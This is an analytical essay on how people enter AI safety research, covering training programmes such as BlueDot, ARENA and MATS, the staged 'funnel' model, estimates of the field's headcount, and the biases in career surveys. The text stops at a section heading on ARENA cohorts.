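# How AI safety researchers entered the field: what surveys, programme records, interviews and biographies show

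## The field, its employers and the staged picture of entry

AI safety research is the study of how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, whether through the systems' own behaviour or through what people do with them. Some of it is technical work on the models, and the rest concerns governance, meaning the laws, standards and institutions that could hold AI developers to safe practice. According to *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, the field grew from a few dozen full-time workers in 2017 to over a thousand in 2025. No degree or licence leads into it the way a medical degree leads into medicine. The organisations that train newcomers describe entry as a series of stages. They use this description to plan programmes and seek funding, and newcomers use it to decide what to do next, so it matters how well it fits the people who actually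 got in.

80,000 Hours' *AI safety technical research* describes a spectrum from empirical to theoretical work. Empirical researchers experiment on existing models. They test whether a model can do something dangerous, look inside it to work out how it reaches its answers (interpretability), or design safeguards meant to hold even if the model is unsafe (control). Theoretical researchers prove theorems and build mathematical frameworks for reasoning about systems that do not exist yet. Most of the jobs are empirical. *Roadmap through AI safety programs for early-career technical researchers* (2026), a guide for newcomers, puts the share above 80%, though that is one person's estimate. The more senior researchers, called research leads, choose the projects, and nearly all hold a PhD. Contributors carry the projects out, often as software engineers, and many of their posts do not require a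 PhD.

### Who pays for the work

Frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models, have their own safety teams. The best known of these labs are Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Among the nonprofits, METR assesses whether advanced models could pose catastrophic risks, and Redwood Research works on AI control. Universities such as Berkeley, Cambridge, Carnegie Mellon and MIT employ professors and doctoral students who work on relevant problems, though much of this work is not labelled as AI safety. Governments now employ safety researchers too, most visibly at the UK's AI Security Institute, which researches the risks of advanced systems and informs policymakers.

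Some researchers have no employer and live on savings or on individual grants from funders such as Coefficient Giving, the largest in the field, and BlueDot Impact, a training organisation. BlueDot Impact reports on its *About us* page that it has granted $12.6 million so far, for career changes and new projects combined. In 2024, MATS, a research fellowship based in Berkeley and London, surveyed former fellows about their careers. Of the 72 who answered, 49% were working or interning on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend) or control, and another 29% were doing alignment research independently. One respondent had tried short-term grants and found them too stressful to continue.

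Because of people like these, it makes sense to date entry by funding rather than employment. A person's **entry** is the start of their first paid or funded post, or first grant, devoted mainly to AI safety. This includes a six-month grant to work alone, but not a year of evening reading or an unpaid part-time project. It also includes a full-time fellowship with a stipend, although many sources treat fellowships as preparation and would date the same person's entry to the job that followed.

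A person's **prior field** is the discipline or occupation in which they last studied or worked before entry. Someone who earned a physics doctorate and then wrote software for a bank has software as their prior field, although they would be counted as a physicist in a survey that asked about degrees.

### Courses, bootcamps and fellowships

The main kinds of training programme differ most obviously in how much of a person's life they take up.

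An introductory course takes little time. BlueDot Impact's *AGI Strategy* (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of what people can) is free and online, and BlueDot says on the course page that "most people start here." The course takes 25 hours, spread over either five days or five weeks. Participants repeat a cycle of three hours of reading and writing followed by a two-hour discussion with a facilitator and about eight other participants. BlueDot requires no particular background, and recent groups have included teachers and lawyers.

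Skills bootcamps such as ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, take participants away from home for a month. ARENA scheduled its ninth round for October and November 2026 in London, with about 30 places. After an optional week on neural network basics, participants spend one week on transformers (the design behind current language models) and interpretability, one on reinforcement learning and one on testing models. They finish with a week-long project of their own. Applicants need to code well in Python and know some linear algebra, calculus and probability. ARENA covers travel, housing and food but pays no stipend.

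In a mentored fellowship, the newcomer does research full time under an established researcher. The winter 2027 round of MATS lasts twelve weeks and pays $6,400 a month plus housing, meals and a computing budget, with mentors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Redwood Research and elsewhere. The time fellows get with their mentors varies. For its autumn 2026 round, MATS set a minimum of one hour a week and had its own research managers help fellows plan their projects. About 2,200 people applied for the summer 2026 round and roughly 120 received offers, according to an unsigned analysis of MATS selection data.

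### The staged funnel

These programmes can be pictured as a funnel, with people moving from the least demanding to the most demanding and fewer reaching each step. The metaphor comes from sales, where many people have some interest in a product, some of them read about it, fewer buy it, and fewer still buy it again. *The funnel model*, from the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), applied the metaphor to the community CEA supports, whose members try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers. Its steps ran from audience to followers, participants, contributors, core members and finally leaders. CEA assigned its projects to the steps, with a newsletter and local groups near the top and grants and one-to-one coaching near the bottom, and then looked for the steps that worked poorly. In an update to supporters, CEA (2018) wrote that each of its models captured one facet of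 the community and hid other important issues.

The *Roadmap* describes entry into technical AI safety as four levels with a job at the end. A newcomer is now likely to meet this version of the staged picture.

| Level | Main example | Terms | Chance of a place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Introductory course | BlueDot | 5 or 6 days, online | No figure; "should be easy" |
| 2. Skills training | ARENA | About a month, or self-study | No figure |
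| 3. Part-time fellowship | SPAR, an online mentoring programme | About 3 months, unpaid | About 20% for people who apply to 3–5 projects |
| 4. Full-time fellowship | MATS | About 3 months, paid, on site | An estimated 3–10%; about 5% at MATS |

Its author thinks a newcomer will probably need several part-time fellowships before one leads to a strong paper. Moving into the field takes several months in the optimistic case and a year or more in the median case.

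*A complete overview of our AI safety talent pipelines* (2026), written by a trainee organiser, starts earlier, before any training. A person first has to hear of AI risk, from a video, a friend or a university group, and then come to care enough to consider working on it. Together, the two versions form a staged funnel that runs from first contact through an introductory course, skills training and a research fellowship to a job, with fewer people at each step.

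The *Overview* uses the staged picture to find leaks, where people drop out or get stuck. Some people watch a documentary about AI risk and nobody tells them where to go next. Some beginners apply straight to MATS, fail, and give up, when somebody could have pointed them to BlueDot, ARENA and SPAR first. At the later stages, some people take one fellowship after another and never move into a job. The author calls this "fellowship hopping" and finds it confusing, because most of these people are applying for jobs the whole time. The author also has doubts about the metaphor, and reminds readers that people are not dots to push through a machine.

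The organisers of TARA, the Technical Alignment Research Accelerator, used the same picture to justify a new programme. They argued in 2025 that introductory courses were reaching thousands of people and fellowships such as MATS expected considerable technical skill, but there was too little in between. So they taught ARENA's material on Saturdays for fourteen weeks in Sydney and Melbourne, to people who could not leave a job or a family for a month. Forty-six people applied, 21 started and 19 finished, at a cost of about A$900 per participant.

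The percentages in the table describe applications, whereas a funnel tracks people. Someone rejected by SPAR in the autumn can apply again in the spring, and many MATS applicants may never have applied to SPAR, so multiplying the rates together gives a meaningless number. Finding where people drop out requires following the same people from one step to the next, which is much harder than counting applications.

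### Order and cause

TARA's case for a programme in the middle of the funnel depends on two separate claims. The first is that people pass through the stages in the order drawn. The second is that the stages bring people into the field who would otherwise have stayed out or come later.

Either claim can be true without the other. Suppose every safety researcher had taken a course, then a bootcamp, then a fellowship. They would all have followed the stages in order, but selective programmes pick people who are already able and determined, and perhaps most of them would have entered the field anyway. Or suppose an introductory course persuades an experienced engineer to care about AI risk, and the engineer goes straight into a job at a lab. The course would have had the effect its organisers hoped for, even though the engineer skipped the bootcamp and the fellowship.

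Hardly anybody claims that people must follow the stages in strict order. The *Roadmap* calls its path approximate and tells people who already have both research and engineering skills to apply only to the top fellowships or directly for jobs. 80,000 Hours likewise tells strong software engineers that they could apply for some research posts immediately. BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety* page strongly recommends taking the strategy course first but does not require it. Some people apply for a job before they study the field. A mid-career grantmaker, commenting on the *Overview*, described seeing a job advertisement from Coefficient Giving, applying, being rejected, and only then looking into the field seriously and taking a BlueDot course.

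A weaker claim, that the order is typical of people who start with little experience, is plausible. But according to the *Roadmap*, a BlueDot certificate improves an applicant's chances elsewhere, and many fellowship mentors assume that applicants know ARENA's material. If selectors reward the earlier steps, the records will include people who took the steps in order, even if the earlier ones taught them nothing.

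Agarwalla and Khandelwal object to the funnel on broader grounds. They write about effective altruism as a whole and draw on about 22 interviews with people considering or making a career change. They argue that a funnel implies a single straight path and leads organisers to measure those who stay, because those who leave are harder to find. One interviewee, whom they call Carla, had already worked as a technical AI researcher, found that research suited her badly, and turned towards mental health work. The funnel model does not account for a path like hers. They still think the model suits an organisation that is hiring, or a group whose members follow similar, linear paths.

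CVs don't show whether someone would have entered the field without a course, so they can't establish that the course was the reason they did. 80,000 Hours puts the number of people BlueDot has reached at over 7,000 and reports that almost 1,000 of them now work full time in safety. It assumes that the courses made each of those people around 10% more likely to join the field, and so estimates the courses' effect as equivalent to nearly 100 careers. This is the right kind of calculation, but the 10% is assumed because data on how many would have entered anyway is missing. At 1%, the estimate would be about ten careers, and at 50%, several hundred.

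### The records and their errors

Four kinds of record bear on these claims: surveys, programme records, interviews and biographies. In surveys, people report details such as their age, their degrees and what influenced them. Programme records show the numbers of applications, places and completions, and sometimes what graduates did afterwards. MATS, for instance, reports that 75% of its alumni from before 2026 now work in AI alignment, transparency and security.

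*Interviews* reveal reasons and false starts that a form would miss, but they cover far fewer people. *New talent is coming to AI safety* (2026) draws on interviews with 18 experienced professionals who were trying to enter the field and seven organisation leaders and talent practitioners. Most of the professionals were found through publicity for the interviewers' previous article, so people who had never come across it were unlikely to be included. *Public biographies*, such as CVs, LinkedIn profiles and personal websites, give dates and employers, and they cover people who never answer surveys. MATS staff used public information to fill gaps left by their 2024 survey. But people write their own profiles, and they seldom mention a failed application or a year out of work.

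Three errors recur across these records. The first is **survivorship bias**, which comes from learning only from people who entered the field and stayed. According to 80,000 Hours, Coefficient Giving surveyed several hundred people in the field, and over 60% named a specific training or outreach project as one of the most important factors in their choice of path. Even if their answers are accurate, they don't show how many others went through the same projects and ended up somewhere else.

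**Non-response bias** arises when the people who answer a survey differ from those who do not. The 72 alumni who answered the 2024 MATS survey were 46% of those eligible, which implies a total of about 157. Of the 72, 56 (78%) were doing alignment work. The share among all eligible alumni could therefore be anywhere from about 36%, if none of the non-respondents were doing alignment work, to about 90%, if all of them were. The true figure is probably well inside that range, but it cannot be determined from the survey alone.

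**Censoring** occurs when a record ends before some of the outcomes it tracks have happened. TARA's first cohort finished at the end of May 2025, and its organisers reported the results that September. By then, one participant had accepted a place on a research programme and three had found part-time safety roles. Anyone from the cohort who found a first safety job the following year appears in that report as not having found one.

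## Deciding who counts as a safety researcher

Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026), in *Studying People to Study AI*, surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics. Of these, 70.9% worked in academia and 67.8% had a PhD or were studying for one. By contrast, McAleese (2025), in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, listed the organisations doing technical safety work and estimated the staff of each. University groups account for only about a fifth of the staff on that list.

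Both figures can be right, because they describe different people. Bo and colleagues recruited mainly from attendees of a research conference, writing to those who had published a paper or held a senior post. McAleese searched for organisations and found mostly nonprofits and companies. Claims about what safety researchers studied, or how old they were when they started, also depend on who was counted.

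A **safety researcher** is someone whose main paid or funded work is research on making AI systems safe or on governing them. Nobody keeps a register of these people, so anyone who wants to count or survey them has to rely on proxies: what they call themselves, their job titles, their publications, the programmes they attended, or their employers.

### What each rule lets in and misses

Self-description is the broadest criterion. Bo and colleagues asked only that respondents identify their own work as relevant to AI safety or ethics, so that independent researchers and governance staff who never publish could take part. This rule misses people who do the work but don't use the label. Counts based on it also depend on how fashionable the label is. Researchers choose the topic tags on their own Google Scholar profiles, and McAleese found 45 profiles tagged "AI governance" in 2022 and over 300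 in 2025. Some of the additional researchers must be new to the subject, but others may be established scholars who added the tag.

Job titles work best for identifying workers in occupations with settled names, which even mainstream AI work lacks. *Identifying the AI Development Workforce* (2026), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, sets out to isolate the people who build AI systems, because existing measures lump together AI-related jobs that need very different skills. The problem is probably worse in safety. A search for "safety" in job titles would miss a software engineer who builds the tools for a lab's alignment experiments, but would include trust-and-safety staff, who deal with abusive users and harmful content.

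Publication records include many people who work on safety only briefly. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) filtered papers from twelve conferences held from 2020 to 2025, first by keyword and then with a language model. They found 9,634 authors whose papers matched only safety keywords, and nearly nine in ten of them had only one paper in the set; 1,233 had more. This method counts a student who helped with a single robustness paper the same as a research lead.

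The same rule misses people whose work rarely reaches conferences. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* (2026) used a language model to sort every paper accepted at the three main machine-learning conferences since 2019. Of the 2,328 safety papers, 657 were on interpretability, 26 on policy and governance, and only nine on control, the main focus of Redwood Research. The count leaves out workshop papers, preprints and blog posts, where much safety work appears. Some publication counts also select indirectly by employer. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) gathered part of its safety literature from a list of 35 labs and some hand-picked authors.

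Sorting people by research topic is no more reliable. The *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) lists the philosopher David Chalmers and Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, among the names associated with "pragmatic interpretability", but neither does interpretability research for a living.

Programme attendance lists provide names and dates, but they include people who attended and then left the field. About a fifth of the MATS alumni who answered the 2024 survey were not doing alignment work. Attendance lists also miss people who went straight into a job, who are probably mostly experienced people. The lists are growing fast, and fellowships are expected to turn out more than 2,000 people in 2026.

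### McAleese's headcount

McAleese identified safety researchers by their employer. McAleese first searched for organisations with Google Search and Gemini Deep Research, an AI tool that searches the web and writes up what it finds. McAleese then estimated the number of full-time equivalents (FTEs) at each organisation from its team page, LinkedIn presence and published work, counting two half-time workers as one FTE. In reply to a reader, McAleese called the final figure "an intuitive guess".

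The September 2025 count, after corrections, has 67 active technical organisations with 604 FTEs. The largest are the UK's AI Security Institute at 50, Anthropic at 40, METR at 31, and Google DeepMind and Apart Research at 30 each. More than half of the organisations have five people or fewer. A second list has 49 non-technical organisations with 500 FTEs. The largest are the European AI Office at 50 and the Centre for the Governance of AI at 40. About 80 of the 500 work for groups McAleese labels as advocacy, such as Pause AI, and many of these people are probably not researchers.

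McAleese's 2022 count had about 300 technical and 100 non-technical FTEs. The technical side therefore doubled in three years, or about 26% a year, and the non-technical side grew fivefold, or about 71% a year. Yet McAleese gives lower growth rates of 21% for technical staff, 24% for technical organisations and roughly 30% for the non-technical side.

The gap arises because McAleese calculated the 2025 rates from curves fitted to every year since 2010, and assumed that each organisation had always been its present size. The estimate for 2010 therefore gives Google DeepMind 30 safety staff in the year it was founded. This assumption inflates the early counts and makes growth look slower. One reader remembered at most 30 people doing research on existential risk from AI in 2015, while the curve shows about 50. McAleese agreed that the curve was too high.

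Comparing the two headcounts directly has the opposite fault of overstating growth, because the 2025 list includes older organisations that the 2022 list had missed. Some estimates also changed for reasons other than hiring. A figure of five was suggested for Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in the discussion under the 2022 version, *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*. The 2025 figure is 25, but I put little weight on that fivefold rise.

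A researcher at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI objected that the post really measures "the number of people working at AI safety organizations". The researcher wrote that many academics work on safety more or less full time without calling it that, and that the post omitted several Chinese groups, including some that do use the label. Some American "responsible AI" initiatives might also belong in the count, the researcher added. McAleese accepted the main point and noted that the post would also miss people who split their time between safety and other work on language models.

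Another reader noticed that McAleese's figures for past years had all gone up since 2022, and reasoned that the true number today might likewise be 50–100% higher than the estimate, or roughly 900 to 1,200 technical staff. But the new way of filling in earlier years explains some of those increases, which weakens the inference.

### Rival figures

The newer figures, from 2026, cover parts of the field. METR had 35 staff in August 2026, according to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese news item that relays a Business Insider story. The Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson roughly estimated safety staffing at the large companies in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (2026). According to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a short summary of the column, her estimate was about 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or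 3.4% of more than 11,000 employees.

| Organisation | McAleese's estimate | Another figure |
|---|---|---|
| METR | 31 | 35 in August 2026 (金融界) |
| Center for Human-Compatible AI | 10 | 18 technical, from a researcher there |
| Google DeepMind, technical staff | 30 | Over 40, from a reader |
| Leverhulme Centre | 25 | Perhaps a quarter of that, from someone who works there |
| OpenAI | 25 (15 technical, 10 governance) | About 200 (Mentat) |

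The estimate works well for METR, a small nonprofit where nearly everyone works on the same thing. It works much less well where safety staff are part of a larger organisation. McAleese's published lists include about 105 people at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic combined, and none at xAI, where the safety team reportedly has two or three members. Six months of hiring could hardly explain the difference between 105 and 373.

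The more likely explanation is a difference in who counts as a safety researcher. For the labs, McAleese included teams working full time on technical safety or interpretability, judging partly from their publications, and added some governance staff. As Mentat points out, Olson's figure comes without a definition of a safety role. It could include people who test models for weaknesses, trust-and-safety staff and policy staff. The three labs employ about a tenth of the field by McAleese's figures, but using Olson's figure for the labs raises that share to more than a quarter.

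Wider definitions give even larger totals. In early 2023, *New 80,000 Hours estimate of the number of people working on reducing AI risk* estimated that 400 people were working directly on preventing an AI-related existential catastrophe, with a 90% confidence interval from 200 to 1,000. It estimated that another 800 were in complementary roles, which would triple the total. *Safety Research & Resources* quotes second-hand a more recent 80,000 Hours estimate of "several thousand people", which includes researchers at major labs and universities.

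BlueDot's figures also suggest that the counts measure different things. BlueDot reports nearly 1,000 alumni in full-time safety roles, which would be most of McAleese's total of about 1,100. Unless almost everyone in the field took a BlueDot course, either BlueDot's "safety role" is a broader category than McAleese's, or McAleese's total is much too low.

### How the list changes the typical path

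Researchers who don't work at a listed safety organisation probably differ from those who do. A professor who moves an existing research group into safety work may never change employer or apply to a fellowship. An engineer at a large lab may transfer from another team or be hired through ordinary technology recruiting. Nonprofits with "AI safety" in their description are easier for a newcomer to find, and they recruit from the same circles that run the courses and fellowships.

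There may be many of these missing people. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* also checked the safety papers for links to known safety organisations, training programmes and funders. Five of nine papers had such a link in 2019, compared with 150 of 954 in 2026. These figures don't show how many safety researchers are missing, because the search missed an estimated 10% of affiliations and many of the unlinked authors may have written one paper and moved on. Still, a list of safety organisations clearly misses most of the groups now publishing safety research at these conferences.

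Suppose an employer list contains 1,100 people, 60% of whom came through a fellowship, but omits another 1,000 academics and company engineers, only 20% of whom did. The true share would be 41%, so someone working from the list would wrongly report that most safety researchers come through fellowships, even if every entry were accurate. A survey of fellowship alumni would overstate that share even more, while a survey of conference authors would probably overstate the share with PhDs.

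### Checking a claim about safety researchers

*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a survey of AI researchers in general, is a useful model because it gives the four facts a reader needs.

1. Population: whom does the claim describe? Here it is AI researchers, so the results can't stand in for safety researchers. For a claim about safety researchers, check whether it includes ethicists, advocates, operations staff or people still in training.
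2. Sampling frame: what list or channel did the names come from? This survey used the email addresses of people who had published at leading machine-learning conferences in 2022. An open call on social media has no such list behind it, and a headcount like McAleese's has a list of organisations instead.
3. Date: when did someone collect the data? The survey ran from 8 to 30 May 2024, so even its newest respondents had published by 2022. In a field that grows by a fifth or more each year, a frame two years old leaves out many recent entrants.
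4. Response rate: how many of those invited took part? The 582 researchers in the sample were 6.2% of those who received the invitation. The emails mentioned AI but not the specific topic, which reduces one source of non-response bias but can't rule out others.

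## Reading surveys for age, discipline and time in the field

In early 2024 AE Studio, a for-profit company that also does alignment research, asked alignment researchers to fill in an anonymous online survey about their age, work, personality and opinions. About 125 people did. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reported that most of them were under 30 and that men outnumbered women by almost nine to one. About 40% had been involved in alignment for two years or more. About 18% (roughly 22 people) were leading or helping to lead an alignment organisation.

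Those figures are nearly three years old. If the field has kept growing at 26% a year, the rate that McAleese's headcounts imply, almost half of the people in it at the end of 2026 joined after the survey. The share is higher if some of the earlier members have left.

The gender ratio is also based on very few women. Berg and colleagues describe the sample as 84% male, which would be about five to one if everyone else were a woman. The percentage and the reported ratio are both consistent with about 105 men, 12 women and eight or so people who gave a different answer or none. In that case, three more or three fewer women would have changed the ratio to seven to one or nearly twelve to one.

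The ratio of men to women also varies with career stage. AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* covers this survey and a parallel one of effective altruists, and someone from MATS commented on it with the fellowship's own numbers. In winter 2023–24, MATS had 4.6 men for each woman among its applicants, four among its fellows and twelve among its mentors. Among applicants for summer 2024, there were 2.6 men for each woman. The survey team then split its own sample by experience and found a ratio closer to five to one at the six-month mark, presumably among the newest respondents, and eight or nine to one at the longer cut-offs.

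### The dispute over who answered

AE Studio recruited almost everyone through posts on the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong, a forum where much of the field's discussion takes place. In its invitation, *Survey for alignment researchers!*, it promised to donate $40 to a safety organisation for every alignment researcher who completed the form. A reader asked whether someone who had taken an introductory course or was attending MATS counted as an alignment researcher. AE Studio replied that the form would ask about such things and that "anyone who is associated with alignment" should take it.

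There was therefore no list of invited people and no response rate. McAleese's headcounts suggest a little over 400 technical FTEs in early 2024, so 125 respondents could be as much as 30% of the field. The true share must be lower, because the survey accepted people whom a headcount of organisations leaves out.

One commenter on *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* doubted that the sample matched what people imagine when they hear "alignment researcher". The commenter had started the form, found it long and given up. They suggested, while calling it speculation, that busy people would do the same, especially when the request came from an unfamiliar company. Those who finished would then be more junior and often not fully employed in the field, and the "leaders" among them would be running small, informal organisations.

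The survey team answered with facts about the sample. About 80% of respondents were currently receiving some kind of funding for their work, and about 75% had been doing it for more than a year. They included people at OpenAI, Anthropic, Redwood Research and METR. The team also argued that one person's low expectations while filling in a form don't show who eventually completed it, and that $40 for fifteen minutes' work is a donation rate of $160 an hour, enough to make the form worth a well-paid researcher's time. (One respondent timed it at half an hour, with the optional questions.)

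The list of employers is the weakest part of this reply. Its 25 entries include AI Safety Camp, a part-time research programme, twice, once under its initials. An organisation needed only one respondent to appear, so the list doesn't show how many respondents worked at each. Google DeepMind, one of the largest employers in the field, is missing, but respondents didn't have to name their employer.

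The funding figure is better evidence. It suggests that most respondents had entered the field, in the sense that they had a paid post or a grant and were not hobbyists. But "some kind of funding" covers a three-month stipend as well as a permanent salary, so the figure is weak evidence of seniority.

Since 75% of respondents had at least one year of experience and 40% had two years or more, about a quarter were in their first year and about 35% in their second. The median respondent was therefore a working researcher in their second year. The commenter was right that this is a junior group by the standards of most professions, and the survey team was right that its respondents were doing alignment research. Neither could show whether the group was more junior than the field as a whole, where many people had also arrived recently.

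Most of the roughly 250 effective altruists who answered AE Studio's parallel survey were over 30, and about 65% had been involved for two years or more. Forum posts can evidently reach older and more experienced people, but the two surveys probably drew on different forums, so the comparison is only weak evidence.

The donation may also have attracted people at the edge of the field by giving them a reason to describe themselves as alignment researchers. One respondent later wrote that they found the survey through a message in AI Safety Camp's Slack channel. They wanted the camp, which was short of money, to get the $40, but they weren't sure they had done enough research to count. AI Safety Camp was the most popular charity, receiving 37 of the 93 donations. The survey team pointed out that only seven of 124 respondents had said they were involved with the camp, and that its public appeal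 for funds could explain its popularity. That is a fair answer, since people can give to a programme they never attended.

The same respondent noticed that the sample seemed to contain two groups. About 55% of those who had published a paper supported pausing AI development, compared with about 75% of those who had not. Anyone quoting a result from this survey would do well to check whether it holds among the published researchers alone, using the tool the company released for splitting the data this way.

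### From age when surveyed to age at entry

"Most alignment researchers are under 30" describes researchers' ages when surveyed, but a career adviser usually wants to know how old they were when they started.

The anonymised answers and the code for the analysis tool are public in a repository called *alignment survey dashboard*. Subtracting each person's years of involvement from their age gives only an approximate age at entry, because involvement can begin before entry. A 27-year-old who reports three years' involvement, the first of them in an unpaid reading group, would appear to have entered at 24 instead of 25. Broad answer categories add more error. If a form records only that someone is 25 to 29 and has two to three years' involvement, they could have started at any age from 22 to nearly 28.

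The published summary does give a minimum for the share of respondents who first got involved before 30. Anyone under 30 in 2024 must have done so, and so must some of the older respondents. The share is therefore more than half, and probably a good deal higher.

If entry means funded work, the minimum share who entered before 30 is lower, because about a fifth of respondents had no current funding. Even if all 25 or so of them were under 30 and had never entered, at least 38 of the remaining 100 would still be under 30, so more than a third of the funded respondents entered before that age. This rules out the claim that people rarely start young, but many of the others could have started at 30 or later.

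Because 60% of respondents had been involved for under two years, most were still close to the age at which they started. This makes the survey more useful for estimating age at entry than it would be in an older profession, where a typical worker started decades ago. However, the ages mostly describe people who entered between 2022 and 2024. The survey misses people who had already left, such as those who entered in 2017 and left in 2021.

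### Checking time in the field against growth

A field that grows quickly will always have many newcomers, and simple arithmetic shows roughly how many to expect. The technical headcount in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* doubled from about 300 to about 600 between 2022 and 2025, a yearly growth factor g of about 1.26. Over two years the field multiplies by g², or about 1.59. If nobody leaves, everyone who was there two years ago is still there, and they make up 1/1.59 of the present total:

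share with under two years' service = 1 − 1/g² ≈ 37%

Berg and colleagues' figures imply that about 60% were newcomers. Sampling error could explain only a little of the difference, since a random sample of 125 would usually fall within nine percentage points of the true share. The gap is wider if the field grew more slowly. At 21% a year, McAleese's rate for technical staff, the expected share is only 32%.

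Departures shrink the older cohorts, so newcomers make up a larger share of those who remain. If a fraction s of the field stays from one year to the next, and newcomers and veterans leave at the same rate, the share with two years or more in the field is s²/g². Setting that equal to 40% gives s ≈ 0.80, so one researcher in five would have to leave every year. At that rate, only about 150 of the 300 people counted in 2022 would still have been working in the field in 2025.

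The sample may be more junior than the field. If nobody leaves and 37% of the field really are newcomers, they would have to be about two and a half times as likely to respond as everyone else to make up 60% of the sample. That doesn't seem far-fetched for a long form posted on forums and shared in a training programme's Slack.

**The meaning of "involved"** could push the figure either way. The survey accepted people without a funded post, who were probably newer than average. If all of the unfunded fifth had been involved for under two years, removing them would lower the share of newcomers from 60% to 50%. But people who counted reading and volunteering from before their first post would have reported *more* years than they had in funded work. That would hide some newcomers, and correcting for it would widen the gap.

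Uneven growth could also explain part of the 60% share of newcomers, but it is unlikely to explain all of it. The 26% annual growth rate is an average over three years, and the survey took place in the middle of them. Growth may have been faster for a while after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. But to produce 60% newcomers with no departures, the field would have had to grow by about 58% a year. Starting from 300 in autumn 2022, it would have reached 600 by March 2024 and then stopped growing for a year and a half.

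Departures from the field and uneven response rates could together explain the survey result. If one person in ten leaves each year, the expected share of newcomers rises from 37% to 49%. Newcomers then need to be only about 1.6 times as likely to respond as everyone else to produce the 60% in the survey. Both numbers are plausible, but many other pairs would fit equally well, so the survey is poor evidence that the field loses people quickly.

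### How the newer surveys found their respondents

Two later surveys give a very different picture of the typical respondent. In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) asked specialists which technical research on AI reliability and security deserved more money. Bo and colleagues (2026) surveyed safety and ethics researchers to find out why so little of the field's work studies people directly.

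| | Berg and colleagues | O'Brien and colleagues | Bo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main route to respondents | Forum posts | Authorship of key technical papers | Attendance at a research conference |
| Respondents | About 125 | 53, of whom 43 gave their background | 93 |
| In academia | No figure in the write-up | About half | 71% |
| Field of work | No figure in the write-up | 84% machine learning or computer science | 34% technical |
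| What the time question covered | Involvement in alignment | Work and postgraduate study in one's main field | Research on AI |
| Typical answer | Under 2 years | 5–10 years | 4 years |
| Age | Most under 30 | Not asked | Not asked |

The surveys counted time in the field from different starting points, so the "typical answer" row is not evidence that the field matured rapidly after 2024.

O'Brien and colleagues asked respondents how long they had worked in their primary area of expertise, including postgraduate education. Someone who spent five years on a computer vision doctorate and moved into safety a month before the survey would answer "5–10 years". The most common answer was 5–10 years, followed by 3–5 years, more than ten years, and under three years.

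Bo and colleagues present their results as years of experience in AI safety and ethics, with an average of 4.4, but they asked about years of research "on AI or AI-related topics". In their sample, 31 of 93 people, a third, reported one or two years. That is close to the 37% that the growth sum predicts, but the match is probably a coincidence, because the survey also counts years people spent working on AI before they turned to safety.

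Recruitment also favoured experienced researchers. O'Brien and colleagues listed 105 technical research topics and invited people who had been first author on key papers about each one, along with some of their co-authors and people other specialists had recommended. Of 515 people invited, 53 rated at least one topic, a response rate of about 10%. The first invitations went out in December 2024, so somebody who had joined the field in the middle of that year was unlikely to have written a key paper by then. The background questions also suited people with some seniority. The options for current position included a doctoral student at least a year into the programme and an industry professional with at least three years' relevant experience, but a recent graduate on a fellowship would have had to tick "other".

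Bo and colleagues approached published or senior conference attendees, put out an open call on social media, and searched Google Scholar for people who had written influential papers. Even so, students make up 29% of the sample. Faculty and other academic researchers make up 42%, and another 19% work for nonprofits. Only seven people work in industry and two in government, so a profile of safety researchers based on this survey would barely cover the frontier labs.

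### What the surveys can show about discipline

Each team's survey design partly determined the mix of disciplines among its respondents. O'Brien and colleagues left governance and social questions out of their list of topics, which helps explain why 84% of those who described their background named machine learning, AI, computer science or engineering, and only 7% (three people) named policy or governance. They also sent 45 late invitations to specialists in topics that had attracted few answers.

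Bo and colleagues wanted a spread of disciplines, and favoured under-represented areas in some of their searches. They ended up with 32 technical researchers, 26 in what they call sociotechnical work (psychology, social science and the study of how people use computers), 25 in governance and ten in philosophy and ethics. A funder can't use either set of figures to work out what share of the whole field has a computing background. The first shows who writes the leading technical papers and answers surveys about them, and the second shows that a broad conference on safe and ethical AI can attract people from all four areas.

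Both teams asked about current expertise or research area, not prior field. A physicist who moved into interpretability five years ago would reasonably answer "machine learning". O'Brien and colleagues offered no separate option for physics, mathematics or biology, so even someone who still identified as a physicist would have had to write it in. Surveys like these probably understate how many people came from other fields, though there is no way to tell by how much.

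More than 55% of the alignment researchers who answered AE Studio's survey agreed that the field should be more multidisciplinary, and one wrote that computer scientists "who don't know much about human nature" dominated it. These answers are evidence of what people in the field believe about its make-up, but a count of degrees could still show that they are wrong.

Small subgroups within larger surveys need even more caution. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, most of them found through papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The safety researchers among them knew slightly less than the others about some standard machine-learning concepts. Because this subgroup is small, the result is limited evidence that safety researchers tend to have weaker technical training.

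But only 9.3% of the respondents were safety researchers, and most of those came from a single Cambridge fellowship, ERA, where Field was also based. Their reported averages are all multiples of one-seventh, allowing for rounding, which suggests that only seven people answered those questions. Comparing this group with published conference authors provides very little evidence about how safety researchers in general have trained.

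## Reading training programmes' records of who came in and where they went

Training programmes choose people by what they have already studied and done, so their records are the best source on what newcomers did before they turned to safety, at least for the small share of applicants who were admitted. Surveys of working researchers mostly cover current expertise. Some programmes also follow up with former participants, and MATS quotes the results when it recruits new ones.

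### Five ARENA cohorts

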